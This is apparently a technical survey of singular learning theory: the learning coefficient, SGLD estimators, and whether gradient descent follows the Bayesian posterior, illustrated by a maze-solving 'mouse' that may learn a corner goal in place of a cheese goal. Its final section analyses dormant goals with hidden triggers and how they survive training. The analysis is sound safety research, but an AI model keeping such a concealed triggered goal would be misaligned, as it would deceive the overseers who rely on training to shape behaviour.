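The dependence of λ on both the architecture and the data is an advantage for predicting the result of one training run, because the person making the prediction usually knows both. To predict from program length, they would first need a universal machine that resembles the network, and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity does not determine which one does. If a convolutional network can easily detect yellow objects, that ease is already reflected in the loss around its cheese-seeking weights, so nobody has to guess how long an instruction for detecting them should be.

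One cannot calculate λ from a description of the goal alone. One needs weights that implement each candidate goal in the network in question, and the result may not hold for another network. Hoogland hopes that most architectural details will turn out not to matter, just as many microscopic details don't affect how a substance behaves near a critical point. Skalse expects the opposite, because different kinds of networks generalise noticeably differently, and thinks it fairly likely that the choice of architecture strongly affects whether a model learns goal-directed behaviour at all. Without an invariance theorem, an argument that training in general favours some goal would need evidence from several architectures.

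The dependence on the training data is a more serious drawback for arguments about goals. The argument is supposed to predict behaviour in the mazes that would separate the cheese-seeker from the corner-seeker, but the training data contains none of those mazes.

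## Networks that are not at a minimum or cannot match the data exactly

The coefficients calculated so far are for weights that minimise the loss, and in nearly all the examples these weights match the data exactly. A trained language model probably meets neither condition, because no setting of its weights reproduces the distribution of human text and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers estimate local learning coefficients for such models anyway, so what the estimates mean depends on how much of the theory still applies.

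| What the theorems assume | Whether it holds for a trained language model |
|---|---|
| The samples are independent | Not for successive words, though roughly for passages from different documents |
| Some weights match the data exactly, or Watanabe's noise condition holds | No exact match exists, and nobody knows about the noise condition |
| The weights are at a local minimum of the loss on the full distribution | Probably not |
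| No equally good solution nearby is more degenerate | Unknown |
| There are enough samples for the leading terms to dominate | Unknown, because the theorems give no threshold |

### Data that no weights can match

The volume law measures excess loss from the best loss the network can reach, so it applies even when the network cannot match the data exactly. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) defines λ this way for unrealizable data. But the step from volume to free energy can fail, because it requires the sampling noise to be small wherever the excess loss is small.

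Watanabe's name for this condition is relatively finite variance. If r is the log ratio between the best weights and w on one sample, there must be a constant c > 0 such that, for every w,

E[r] ≥ c · E[r²].

The left side is the excess loss. If it equals t, the variance of r is at most t/c, so the noise over n samples is at most about √(nt/c). Realizable data satisfy the condition, and so do unrealizable data if a single setting of the weights is best and the model is regular there. When the data are unrealizable and the model is singular, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) reports that the condition holds in some cases and fails in others.

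A model with one weight can violate this condition. Suppose a model with weight w predicts the point (w, w²) in the plane, with normal noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The true mean is (0, 1/2), which isn't on this curve. The squared distance from the prediction to the true mean is w² + (w² − 1/2)² = 1/4 + w⁴, so the excess loss is w⁴/2 and λ = 1/4. But near w = 0 the prediction moves in proportion to w, so the variance of r is about w². The ratio of this variance to the excess loss grows without limit as w approaches 0, so no constant c works.

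Sampling noise then moves the best fit far along the curve and adds to the free energy a random term that grows like n^(1/3). With a million samples, if the average of the first coordinate is one standard error off, this term is about 60, while λ log n is 3.5. The coefficient λ still describes the volume correctly, but it no longer determines the free energy.

The condition also fails when several distributions are equally good. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give the example of a single neuron fitted to a symmetric plateau. The neuron can only produce a rising or a falling curve, and the two fit equally badly. They prove that the expected free energy then contains a term −μ√n, which is larger in magnitude than λ log n for large n. The coefficient of log n becomes an average of the two solutions' coefficients,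 weighted by each solution's chance of fitting the sample best.

The √n appears because two solutions with equal loss on the full distribution will not have equal loss on a particular dataset. Suppose their losses on a single data point have a root-mean-square difference of 0.1, with neither better overall, and their coefficients differ by 5.

| Samples n | Advantage of the lower coefficient, 5 log n | Typical chance difference, 0.1√n | Probability that the posterior favours the lower coefficient |
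|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 100 | 76% |
| 100,000,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 54% |

When two solutions make different predictions but fit equally well on average, more data make the coefficient matter less, whereas more data make it matter more when the solutions predict the same things. This problem does not arise for the mouse if the cheese is always in the corner and both goals lead to the same moves. It would arise if the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker made mistakes in different training mazes and the mistakes happened to balance. Exact balance is unlikely unless a symmetry produces it, as it does for the neuron.

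Much of the theory still holds when several distributions are equally good. Around any one of them, the usual free energy formula holds if the noise condition holds there. The λ/n term in the generalisation error also still holds where the noise condition does, but only as an average over training samples. Watanabe finds that the error for any one sample also includes random terms of the same size.

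### A posterior over models that nobody believes

A more philosophical objection is that a prior over weights seems to assert that some setting of the weights generated the data. Nobody believes that any setting of a language model's weights generated human text. A consistent Bayesian should therefore put nearly all the probability on other hypotheses, and the posterior odds between two settings seem to compare hypotheses that are both almost certainly false.

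Watanabe replies by treating the model and the prior as fictional candidates from the start. Anyone who adopts a prior and a model treats the order of the samples as irrelevant. Bruno de Finetti proved that such data behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution, which the model may be unable to express. The expected free energy then equals the entropy of the sample plus the divergence of the learner's predictions from that unknown distribution. So a lower free energy means better prediction even if the model is false. Reading free energy as a description length gives a similar defence, since a code can be short even if nobody believes it describes how the data arose.

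These replies justify using the free energy as a score, but they don't justify reading the posterior odds as probabilities that a solution is true. Arguments about learned goals depend instead on whether the posterior resembles what training produces, which is an empirical question.

### When nearby weights have lower loss

Stopping short of a minimum is a more serious problem, because the definition of λ then fails. Suppose the loss is w² and training stops at w* = 0.1. The excess loss is w² − 0.01, which is negative for every weight between −0.1 and 0.1. The weights whose excess loss is at most ε form an interval of length 2√(0.01 + ε). The length is 0.283 for ε = 0.01 and 0.201 for ε = 0.0001, and as ε shrinks it approaches 0.2 instead of zero. A volume that approaches a positive constant has exponent 0, so every point with lower loss nearby would count as perfectly simple, whatever the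 network computes there.

Counting only the weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, above or below, doesn't help. Those weights form two short intervals with a total length of about 20ε, so the exponent is 1, as it is at any point on a slope.

### How the estimator works

In practice, researchers use a method that Lau and colleagues adapted from Watanabe's information criterion, rather than measuring volumes. The method returns a number at any point, whether or not that point is a minimum.

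It starts from a tempered posterior, in which the factor e^(−n·L_n(w)) becomes e^(−nβ·L_n(w)) for some β that is usually well below 1. This weakens the pull of the data, as if there were only nβ samples. By the volume law, and ignoring the multiplicity, the tempered posterior gives an excess loss of t a probability proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt). The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean rise in loss by nβ therefore recovers λ:

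λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the tempered posterior − L_n(w*)).

Watanabe proved that β = 1/log n works for large n. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000, and the estimate still has a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 2 if λ is 100.

To keep the average local, Lau and colleagues multiply the posterior by e^(−γ|w − w*|²/2), which acts like a spring of strength γ between w and w*. They conjecture that for suitable γ this leaves the coefficient unchanged, but have no proof. No one can calculate the average exactly for a large network, so they sample from the posterior by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

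1. Start at w*.
2. Choose a random batch of training samples and calculate the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Move the weights by η/2 times the sum of two pulls, nβ times the downhill gradient and γ times the displacement back to w*. Then add random noise of variance η to each weight.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, and discard the early ones.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

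Each step costs about as much as a step of training. The settings affect the answer as follows.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | Only the steepest features of the loss register | Sampling becomes unstable, and lower loss nearby can make the estimate negative |
| Spring strength γ | The chain drifts away to other solutions | The spring sets the spread of the weights, and the estimate is too low |
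| Step size η | The chain doesn't spread far enough, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or infinite |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Only time is lost |

For a quadratic minimum, the effect of the spring has an exact formula. In a direction where the loss has curvature κ (its second derivative), the tempered posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβκ + γ). The mean rise in loss is κ/2 times this variance, so the direction contributes

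½ · κ/(κ + γ/(nβ))

to the estimate, instead of the correct 1/2. Directions much flatter than γ/(nβ) hardly count.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports settings of nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, so γ/(nβ) is 30. A direction with curvature 300 then contributes 0.45 to the estimate, one with curvature 3 contributes 0.05, and one with curvature 0.3 contributes 0.005. This may partly explain why estimates for models with billions of weights are only in the hundreds.

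The chains for that model had 100 steps, with a step size of 0.0001 or 0.00001. In a direction where the loss is flat, the variance of the weights reaches 95 per cent of its long-run value by the last step with the larger step size, but only 26 per cent with the smaller.

Negative estimates arise when the chain finds lower loss than it started with. For the loss w² with a negligible spring, the average of w² over the tempered posterior is 1/(2nβ), so

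λ̂ = 1/2 − nβ·w*².

At w* = 0.1, the estimate is 0.4 if nβ is 10 and −9.5 if nβ is 1,000. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger spring to avoid negative estimates, but warn that these can stop the chain from exploring enough. A positive estimate therefore doesn't prove that w* is a minimum, because the settings may have kept the chain from reaching points with lower loss.

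### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but these networks are singular. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their global coefficients in 2024. For two 100-by-100 matrices, which have 20,000 weights in total, and a correct output that is always zero, the formula gives λ = 3,750, compared with 10,000 for a regular model of that size. The local coefficient is also 3,750 where both matrices are zero. If the first is zero and the second is invertible, the network still outputs zero, but the local coefficient is 5,000.

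Lau and colleagues ran the estimator on 545 random networks of this kind, with about a thousand to 100 million weights and up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates closely matched the exact values across the whole range. They remained accurate when the solution came from ordinary training instead of being constructed. In a separate test on a small nonlinear network, a sampler that used small random batches of data gave nearly the same estimates as a slower one that used all the data at every step.

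The authors acknowledge a flaw in the comparison on linear networks. The formula gives the lowest coefficient of any best solution, while the estimator measured the coefficient at a randomly chosen one. The two can differ, as the 3,750 and 5,000 above show, so an estimate that matched the formula might have been too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this flaw in *From Global to Local* by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. They tested five samplers on maximally degenerate solutions in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and on more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where the calculation was still feasible.

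Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked networks more reliably, which is what most applications need. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones, while the RMSProp variant's estimates were too high at typical solutions.

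They also tried both samplers on single attention heads in a four-layer language model, where no exact values exist. The RMSProp variant gave consistent curves over training and failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but wrong numbers with no obvious sign of a problem.

No theorem explains why these samplers work. The usual guarantees require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the solution. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the guarantees fail for any N above one. For example, if the loss is w⁴, η·nβ is 0.01 and the chain gets beyond w = 10, each downhill step overshoots and lands further out on the other side. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why real chains stay in the region where they behave well.

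The linear networks also satisfy assumptions that do not hold for a language model. Their data are generated so that the network can match the data distribution exactly, and their samples are independent. In the experiments by Lau and colleagues with a million samples, γ was 1, so γ/(nβ) was about 0.00001, compared with 30 for the Pythia model. The two kinds of network also differ in curvature, but the tests did not examine settings similar to those used for Pythia.

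### Estimates as coefficients of a simpler data distribution

Chen and Murfet give a reason why estimates could be meaningful away from a minimum. A network that has learned the common patterns in its data but not the rare ones might be at a minimum of the loss it would have if the rare patterns did not exist.

The mouse's two-weight network, with w1 for cheese in the corner and w2 for cheese elsewhere, is enough to see the idea. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, and the right values are now 0 and 1. The loss, up to a factor very close to one, is

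w1² + 0.001·(w2 − 1)².

Training has stopped at w1 = w2 = 0, where the mouse has learned the common case only. This isn't a minimum, since raising w2 would lower the loss. With γ = 1, the estimator gives these values if the sampling is perfect:

| nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | −0.06 |
| 10,000 | −9.0 |

If nβ is 10, the pull from the rare mazes has little effect, and the estimate is close to 1/2, the exact coefficient of the loss w1², which leaves out the rare mazes. If nβ is 10,000, the chain reaches the unlearned behaviour, and the estimate can't be interpreted as a coefficient.

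For text, Chen and Murfet define patterns by applying singular value decomposition to the table of probabilities that one string of tokens follows another. This splits the table into a sum of simpler tables, called modes, ordered by strength. In a large collection of text, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to a following "to". Another mostly involves closing brackets. They drop the weak modes and call the valid probability distribution nearest to the result the effective true distribution.

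Their theorem compares the estimate on the real data with the estimate on the effective distribution. Let A be an upper bound on the difference between the gradients of the two losses everywhere the chain goes, and let B be the same for the difference between the losses themselves. If A and B are both small, the estimates are close. With the Pythia settings, a largest curvature of 20 and gradients no longer than 10, the two estimates differ by at most about 10A + 20B. Because nβ multiplies the bound, lowering nβ allows more modes to be dropped without visibly changing the estimate. They describe β as setting the resolution at which the estimator measures the loss.

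This argument has several gaps. The theorem assumes large batches, while practical estimates use small ones. Chen and Murfet argue that A and B are plausibly small but don't measure them. They also don't show that trained weights are at a minimum of the effective loss, only that this is more reasonable to expect than their being at a minimum of the full loss.

The theorem also requires the curvature to stay below γ/(nβ) wherever the chain goes, which means below 30 for the Pythia settings. They found no measurements for large transformers, and cite a small image network whose largest curvature was about 150. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, since the mouse example violates it and still gives a sensible answer at low nβ. But meeting it at a quadratic minimum makes the estimate less than half the true coefficient, because the formula for the spring shows that each direction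 then contributes less than 1/4.

### What an estimate for a large model measures

Taken literally, the estimate measures how much the loss on the patterns the network has learned rises when noise moves the weights by an amount that nβ and γ determine. This is useful for tracking one network through training with the settings fixed. A higher estimate at a later checkpoint is evidence that the loss has become more sensitive to the exact weights, and the check on Pythia's compressibility is consistent with this interpretation.

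The estimate is a poor substitute for λ for comparing two separate solutions, because the spring removes one of λ's main advantages, which is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. In the network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the equivalent weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have λ = 1/2. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the estimates are about 0.06 and 0.43, a sevenfold difference due only to scale. Lau and colleagues got a constant estimate when they rescaled the layers of a small network over eight orders of magnitude, but only after adjusting the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling.

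Suppose someone estimates λ at 500 for a corner-seeking language-model agent and 510 for a cheese-seeking one. The formula for posterior odds would turn a true difference of 10 in λ into odds of 10^60 to one after a million samples. But a difference of 10 in the estimates could come from the scale of the weights, the step size or an unlearned pattern, so it doesn't support that calculation. The estimates may also leave out evidence from mazes with the cheese outside the corner, the only mazes that distinguish the two goals. If those mazes are rare in training, a low nβ gives the coefficient of a loss in which they hardly count.

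## Whether gradient descent selects what the Bayesian posterior prefers

The coefficient λ helps determine where a Bayesian posterior concentrates. To predict what a real network will learn, we must also assume that training ends where the posterior concentrates. Taken literally, this means that if a region holds 90 per cent of the posterior, about 90 per cent of training runs end there. A weaker version of the assumption is that a run tends towards low free energy among the solutions it can reach.

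Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step, SGD computes the loss on a small random batch of data and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. It produces a single setting of the weights, which depends on the starting point, the step size and the order of the batches. The posterior depends on none of these. It changes with the number of samples n, while SGD changes the weights at every step. Samples and steps increase together if every batch is new, but if training reuses a fixed dataset, the posterior stays the same while the weights keep changing.

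### Noise that moves a network towards lower λ

The sampler that researchers use to estimate λ is gradient descent with random noise added. If it runs long enough, it visits each region in proportion to the region's tempered posterior probability. If the noise from SGD's random batches behaved the same way, the literal premise would eventually hold. Levine also cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule.

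A larger region of nearly optimal weights is not necessarily easier to reach by chance, because λ describes only the weights near the minimum, not how many starting points lead down to it. Suppose that a single weight starts uniformly at random between 0 and 10, and that the loss slopes down to a quadratic minimum from points below 9 and to a quartic minimum from points above 9. Without noise, gradient descent ends at the quadratic minimum in 90 per cent of runs, but the posterior odds in favour of the quartic minimum grow like n^(1/4), where n is the number of training examples.

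A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* accepted that volume clusters around degenerate points as the tolerance shrinks, but saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to them. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes such a mechanism for an idealised kind of noise.

Suppose the loss is w1⁴w2², which is zero along both axes. Near the w1 axis the loss rises like w2², so λ = 1/2. Near the w2 axis it rises like w1⁴, so λ = 1/4. A network on the w1 axis fits perfectly and has zero gradient, but noise keeps pushing w2 away from zero. The loss then also slopes down towards smaller w1, which on average pulls w1 towards zero with a strength of 2/w1. When the network reaches the origin, it moves onto the w2 axis and, in the limit of small steps, stays there. If the step size is 0.001 and the gradient noise has variance 2 in each direction,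 a network that starts at w1 = 1 takes about 500,000 steps on average to reach the origin.

Larsson derives a candidate for this motion for any analytic loss. In this candidate, the network drifts through perfect fits with decreasing λ until it reaches the lowest λ it can get to without leaving the set of perfect fits. Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to this motion. The argument also requires noise of the same size in every direction, which real batch noise does not have. With squared error, for example, a network that fits every training example exactly has a gradient of zero on every batch, so both the noise and the drift disappear.

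*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stages of ordinary SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that if SGD settles into a local steady state, that state is effectively a tempered posterior, adjusted for how accessible different weights are.

### Solutions that gradient descent does not find

How easily training can reach a solution may matter a great deal. Suppose a model must learn to tell whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of 100 bits is odd or even, a task known as learning parity. There are 2^100 possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 110 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below one in a thousand.

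A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are a network's weights can solve this task too. If the weights that compute the right answer make up 2^(−2,000) of weight space, they dominate the posterior soon after 2,000 examples, because each example halves the likelihood of weights that only guess. Gradient descent generally fails when the subset is large. The answers for any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has not found the right subset gets almost the same average gradient whichever subset is right.

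Levine describes a related theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz about two-layer networks learning a target that depends on only a few inputs. Training proceeds in stages, and the time before each stage depends on how many new inputs the network has to find at once. If the inputs are +1 or −1, a network can learn x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 by adding one input at a time. To learn x1x2x3 alone, it has to find all three together, which takes much longer. The coefficient λ describes the loss around the finished solution, so it contains no information about how long the network takes to find these inputs.

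The training method also affects which solution a run reaches. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) compares solutions to the same task from SGD and from AdamW, a common variant that adapts its step sizes and can shrink the weights. The estimated coefficients for one block of the network differed thirtyfold. Some of this is compatible with the Bayesian account, because shrinking the weights acts like a change of prior. Still, anyone making a forecast from λ has to specify the training method as well as the architecture and the data.

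### A toy network with a known posterior

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied both Bayesian learning and gradient descent in a small network with 18 weights. The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and then reconstructs them. The weights assign each number a direction in the plane, and in the important solutions these directions point to the corners of regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six numbers, and a pentagon leaves one out.

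| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the missing number | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon fixes three more weights than the plain pentagon, which raises λ by 3/2. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. They then drew weights from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and found the switch between 600 and 700.

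They also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 samples. Some runs started near a square, and 400 others started from weights drawn from the posterior at 100 samples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of the known polygons, and the estimated λ rose at each step.

However, SGD never moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 samples. Some runs moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. That solution has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so to leading order the posterior does not prefer it to the hexagon at any sample size. The premise that gradient descent selects what the posterior prefers, taken literally, therefore fails even in this small network.

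Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. SGD may not make every move the posterior makes, because the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they observed, and was inconclusive for those two.

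To leading order, the posterior moves to a solution with lower loss only if that solution has a higher λ. If its λ were lower as well, the posterior would have concentrated on it from the start. Transitions in which λ falls are therefore a problem for the hypothesis.

### Stages in small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found such falls. It estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights, used plateaus in the estimates to divide training into five stages, and then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

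| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | To pass on information about the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

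The estimated λ fell in the third stage. A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer linear rules from examples in its input and became good at the task by step 40,000. Between then and step 320,000, its estimated λ also fell, many of its normalisation weights went to zero, and it got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

If the loss stays constant, a fall in λ lowers the free energy, and a drift like the one Larsson describes could produce it. But Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory fully accounts for these stages. They never sampled the posterior, and they don't claim that changes in λ caused the changes in behaviour. Their results are good evidence that the estimates detect changes in how a network computes, but not that a posterior would change in the same order. Elliott and colleagues still call the connection between the theory and stages in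 SGD conjectural.

### A general solution that training abandons

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with two known solutions. The input is a series of up to 16 noisy examples of a linear rule, and the network has to predict each answer from the examples before it. During training, each rule comes from a fixed list of M. The general solution fits a rule to the examples and works for any rule. The specialised solution identifies which of the M listed rules best match the examples. It is more accurate than the general solution on the training distribution but fails on rules outside the list.

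They trained a transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at each value of M, using new data in every batch.

| Rules in the list | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | To the specialised solution, with at most a slight detour |
| 16 to 128 | Towards the general solution, then to the specialised one |
| 182 and 256 | To a point between the two |
| 362 or more | To the general solution, where it stayed |

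The free energy formula offers an explanation. If the general solution has a lower λ and a higher loss, the posterior favours it at first and the specialised solution later. With a longer list, the specialised solution has more rules to store and gains less accuracy from them, so the switch should come later. It did come later, with the network closest to the general solution at step 2,570 for 16 rules and at step 14,700 for 128.

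The estimates of λ partly support this explanation. The estimates for the specialised solution rose with M and passed the value for the general solution at about the list length where the detour began. But they unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules. The estimates for the shortest lists were probably too low because the sampling had not settled.

The explanation fails for long lists. For any finite M, the specialised solution has a slightly lower loss, so the posterior must eventually switch to it. Yet the network with 362 rules came closest to the general solution at step 28,300 and was still close to it at step 150,000. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons but reach no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to store the rules, it may need more steps, it may lose its ability to change, or training may not follow the posterior. They ran one random seed for each list length,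 though three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

### Grokking and the time to a transition

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. The dataset is fixed, so a change in the posterior can't explain the delay. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore treats which solution the posterior prefers and when SGD reaches it as separate questions.

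The paper tracks networks that learn to add numbers modulo 53 and averages the results over 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data improved, while accuracy on the training data hardly changed. We would expect this if SGD moved from a memorising solution to one that fits the training data equally well but has a lower λ.

The evidence for this ranking is the measured fall in λ, because the paper's exact formulas don't independently confirm it. For the experiment's network of 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorisation and a reference value of 80,896 for generalisation. These figures aren't comparable, because the one for memorisation is calculated with the first layer frozen and counts only the second. The generalising solution may also use fewer distinct neurons than the number on which the reference value is based.

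*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the time to a transition depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions, a hypothesis taken from the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the relationship had the expected direction, but the free-energy difference explained little of the variation in timing. The analysis left out the 332 that never grokked, which may include the slowest cases.

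Lakkapragada repeated the test with 60 runs of the toy model that Chen and colleagues used. The direction of the relationship depended on the method for detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier, not on the difference in energy between the start and the end. The barrier between two solutions may therefore predict the timing of transitions better, and Lakkapragada suggests measuring it in future work.

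### Opposing staircases

Levine's September 2026 survey of mathematical problems in AI safety includes one called "Opposing staircases", which asks for a theorem connecting gradient descent to λ in deep linear networks. If training starts from small weights, these networks learn the components of the correct map one at a time, strongest first. With two layers, a component whose final strength is s has a strength a that follows

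τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. If both components start at 0.001, one with s = 2 is half learned at about 1.9τ and one with s = 1 at about 3.5τ. The loss therefore falls like a staircase. On each step, the network lingers near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead down.

The conjecture is that as the loss falls in steps, a measure of complexity rises in steps. Levine asks for a proof or a refutation, but the measure is not settled. λ is undefined at a saddle, because some nearby weights have lower loss. One candidate Levine mentions is the exponent with which the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks as ε goes to zero.

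This candidate doesn't seem to work. For two weights with loss (ab − 1)², there is a saddle at a = b = 0. The nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's are roughly those with |ab| ≤ ε/2, and their area shrinks like ε·log(1/ε), so the exponent of ε is 1. At the minimum the exponent is 1/2, so the measure falls as the network learns. In larger networks, the exponent can't exceed 1 at any saddle. The loss near a saddle takes values both above and below the saddle's, so the weights within ε of the saddle's loss form a layer whose thickness is at least proportional to ε. The measure therefore can't keep rising from saddle to saddle as the network learns more components.

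Levine also suggests running the estimator from Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase, but the estimates would depend on the sampler's settings, so a theorem would still need a definition.

### What a forecast can assume

These results don't justify treating posterior odds as the probabilities of different training outcomes. The evidence better supports the premise that if a run can move between two equally good solutions without raising its loss, noise tends to favour the one with the lower λ. Larsson's analysis supports this for idealised noise, and the falls in λ during grokking are consistent with it. When the solutions differ in loss, the free energy formula can sometimes predict the order in which a network passes through them, as it did for lists of up to 128 rules, but it can't yet predict whether the network will move to the last one.

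Suppose the cheese is always in the corner and corner-seeking has the lower λ. If a low-loss path connects the corner-seeking weights to the cheese-seeking ones, and training noise resembles Larsson's, a long training run is more likely to end in corner-seeking. If a barrier separates them, the outcome depends on which goal the network reaches first. In the simplified cheese game that Elliott and colleagues studied, both λ and ease of discovery favoured the corner. If the goal with the lower λ is harder to find, we can't predict the result from λ alone.

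## The cost of unused, duplicated and error-correcting parts

Even if training always settled where λ is lowest, λ and program length could rank solutions differently, because parts that a solution doesn't strictly need don't affect the two measures equally. Besides the part that steers the mouse to the corner, its network might contain weights with no connection to the output, or a dormant second goal that would take over in mazes with red walls, which never occur in training. It might also contain a second copy of the corner-finding part, or a part that repairs errors in the route.

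The Kolmogorov complexity of a function doesn't depend on how a program computes it. Of these extras, only the dormant goal can raise it, because no other extra changes what the mouse does in any maze. Comparing programs that behave identically requires counting the bits in each program as written.

| Extra part | Cost in program length | Cost in λ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that do nothing | None, because the shortest program leaves them out | None |
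| Dormant mechanism | The bits that state the mechanism and its trigger | None for the content, and between 0 and 1/2 for keeping a simple trigger shut |
| Second copy | A few bits to run the same code again | 1/4 in a model with two neurons |
| Error correction | The bits that state the correcting machinery | Up to 1/2 for each entry in the machinery, minus a saving on each entry it protects |

### Idle and dormant parts

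Idle weights add nothing to λ, like the second weight in the strip example. Idle code also adds almost nothing to a function's complexity under measures that count every program for the function, as Lang's version of Solomonoff induction does. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues for such a measure on the grounds that having many codes is another way for a function to be simple. But specifying any one way of filling b idle bits takes b bits.

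A dormant goal in a network is like one particular filling, such as the exception for red walls in the earlier example. This is an inference from the volume law, not a published result. A small model can separate how much the goal reduces the volume from how much its trigger does.

Let the dormant mechanism have ten weights, v1 to v10, and let a switch weight t determine how much of its output leaks into the mouse's behaviour in ordinary mazes. All eleven weights lie between −1 and 1. The right amount of leakage is zero, so the excess loss is

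t² · (v1² + … + v10²)/10.

Where t is zero and the mechanism's weights are not all zero, this behaves like a constant times t², so keeping the switch off gives λ = 1/2. This value would be the same for a mechanism with a thousand weights, and it doesn't depend on what the mechanism would do if switched on.

Now suppose the mechanism pursues the second goal only if each of its ten weights is within 0.1 of a particular value. Such settings make up 0.1^10 of the possibilities, or one in ten billion. Since the scrambled settings fit the training mazes just as well, the posterior probability of an intact mechanism is roughly one in ten billion, however many mazes the mouse has seen. The penalty for the intact mechanism is about 33 bits, a constant that λ leaves out. The penalty for the switch is ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits after a million mazes.

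Nearly all the networks with the same λ have meaningless values in the ten weights that would encode a dormant goal, so such a goal is not likely just because it adds nothing to λ.

The switch can add less than 1/2 to λ. Many networks use neurons that output exactly zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If ordinary mazes always keep the switch's input well below its threshold, small changes to the threshold don't change the output, and the switch adds nothing to λ. Specifying the switch still takes a constant number of bits, which is 2.3 if a fifth of the possible thresholds keep it off.

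Gradient descent can treat a dormant mechanism differently than the posterior does. With t at zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the ten weights is zero on every batch, so plain gradient descent leaves them unchanged. A mechanism the network learned from earlier data could therefore survive after the data stop triggering it. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would erase it. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, unused weights halve about every 7,000 steps.

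### Duplicates

A second copy of a mechanism can raise λ less than a spare part that must contribute nothing to the output. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by a weight u, applies the hyperbolic tangent (a smooth S-shaped function), and multiplies the result by a weight a. The right output is tanh(x), so one neuron with a = u = 1 is enough. Both weights matter, so λ = 1.

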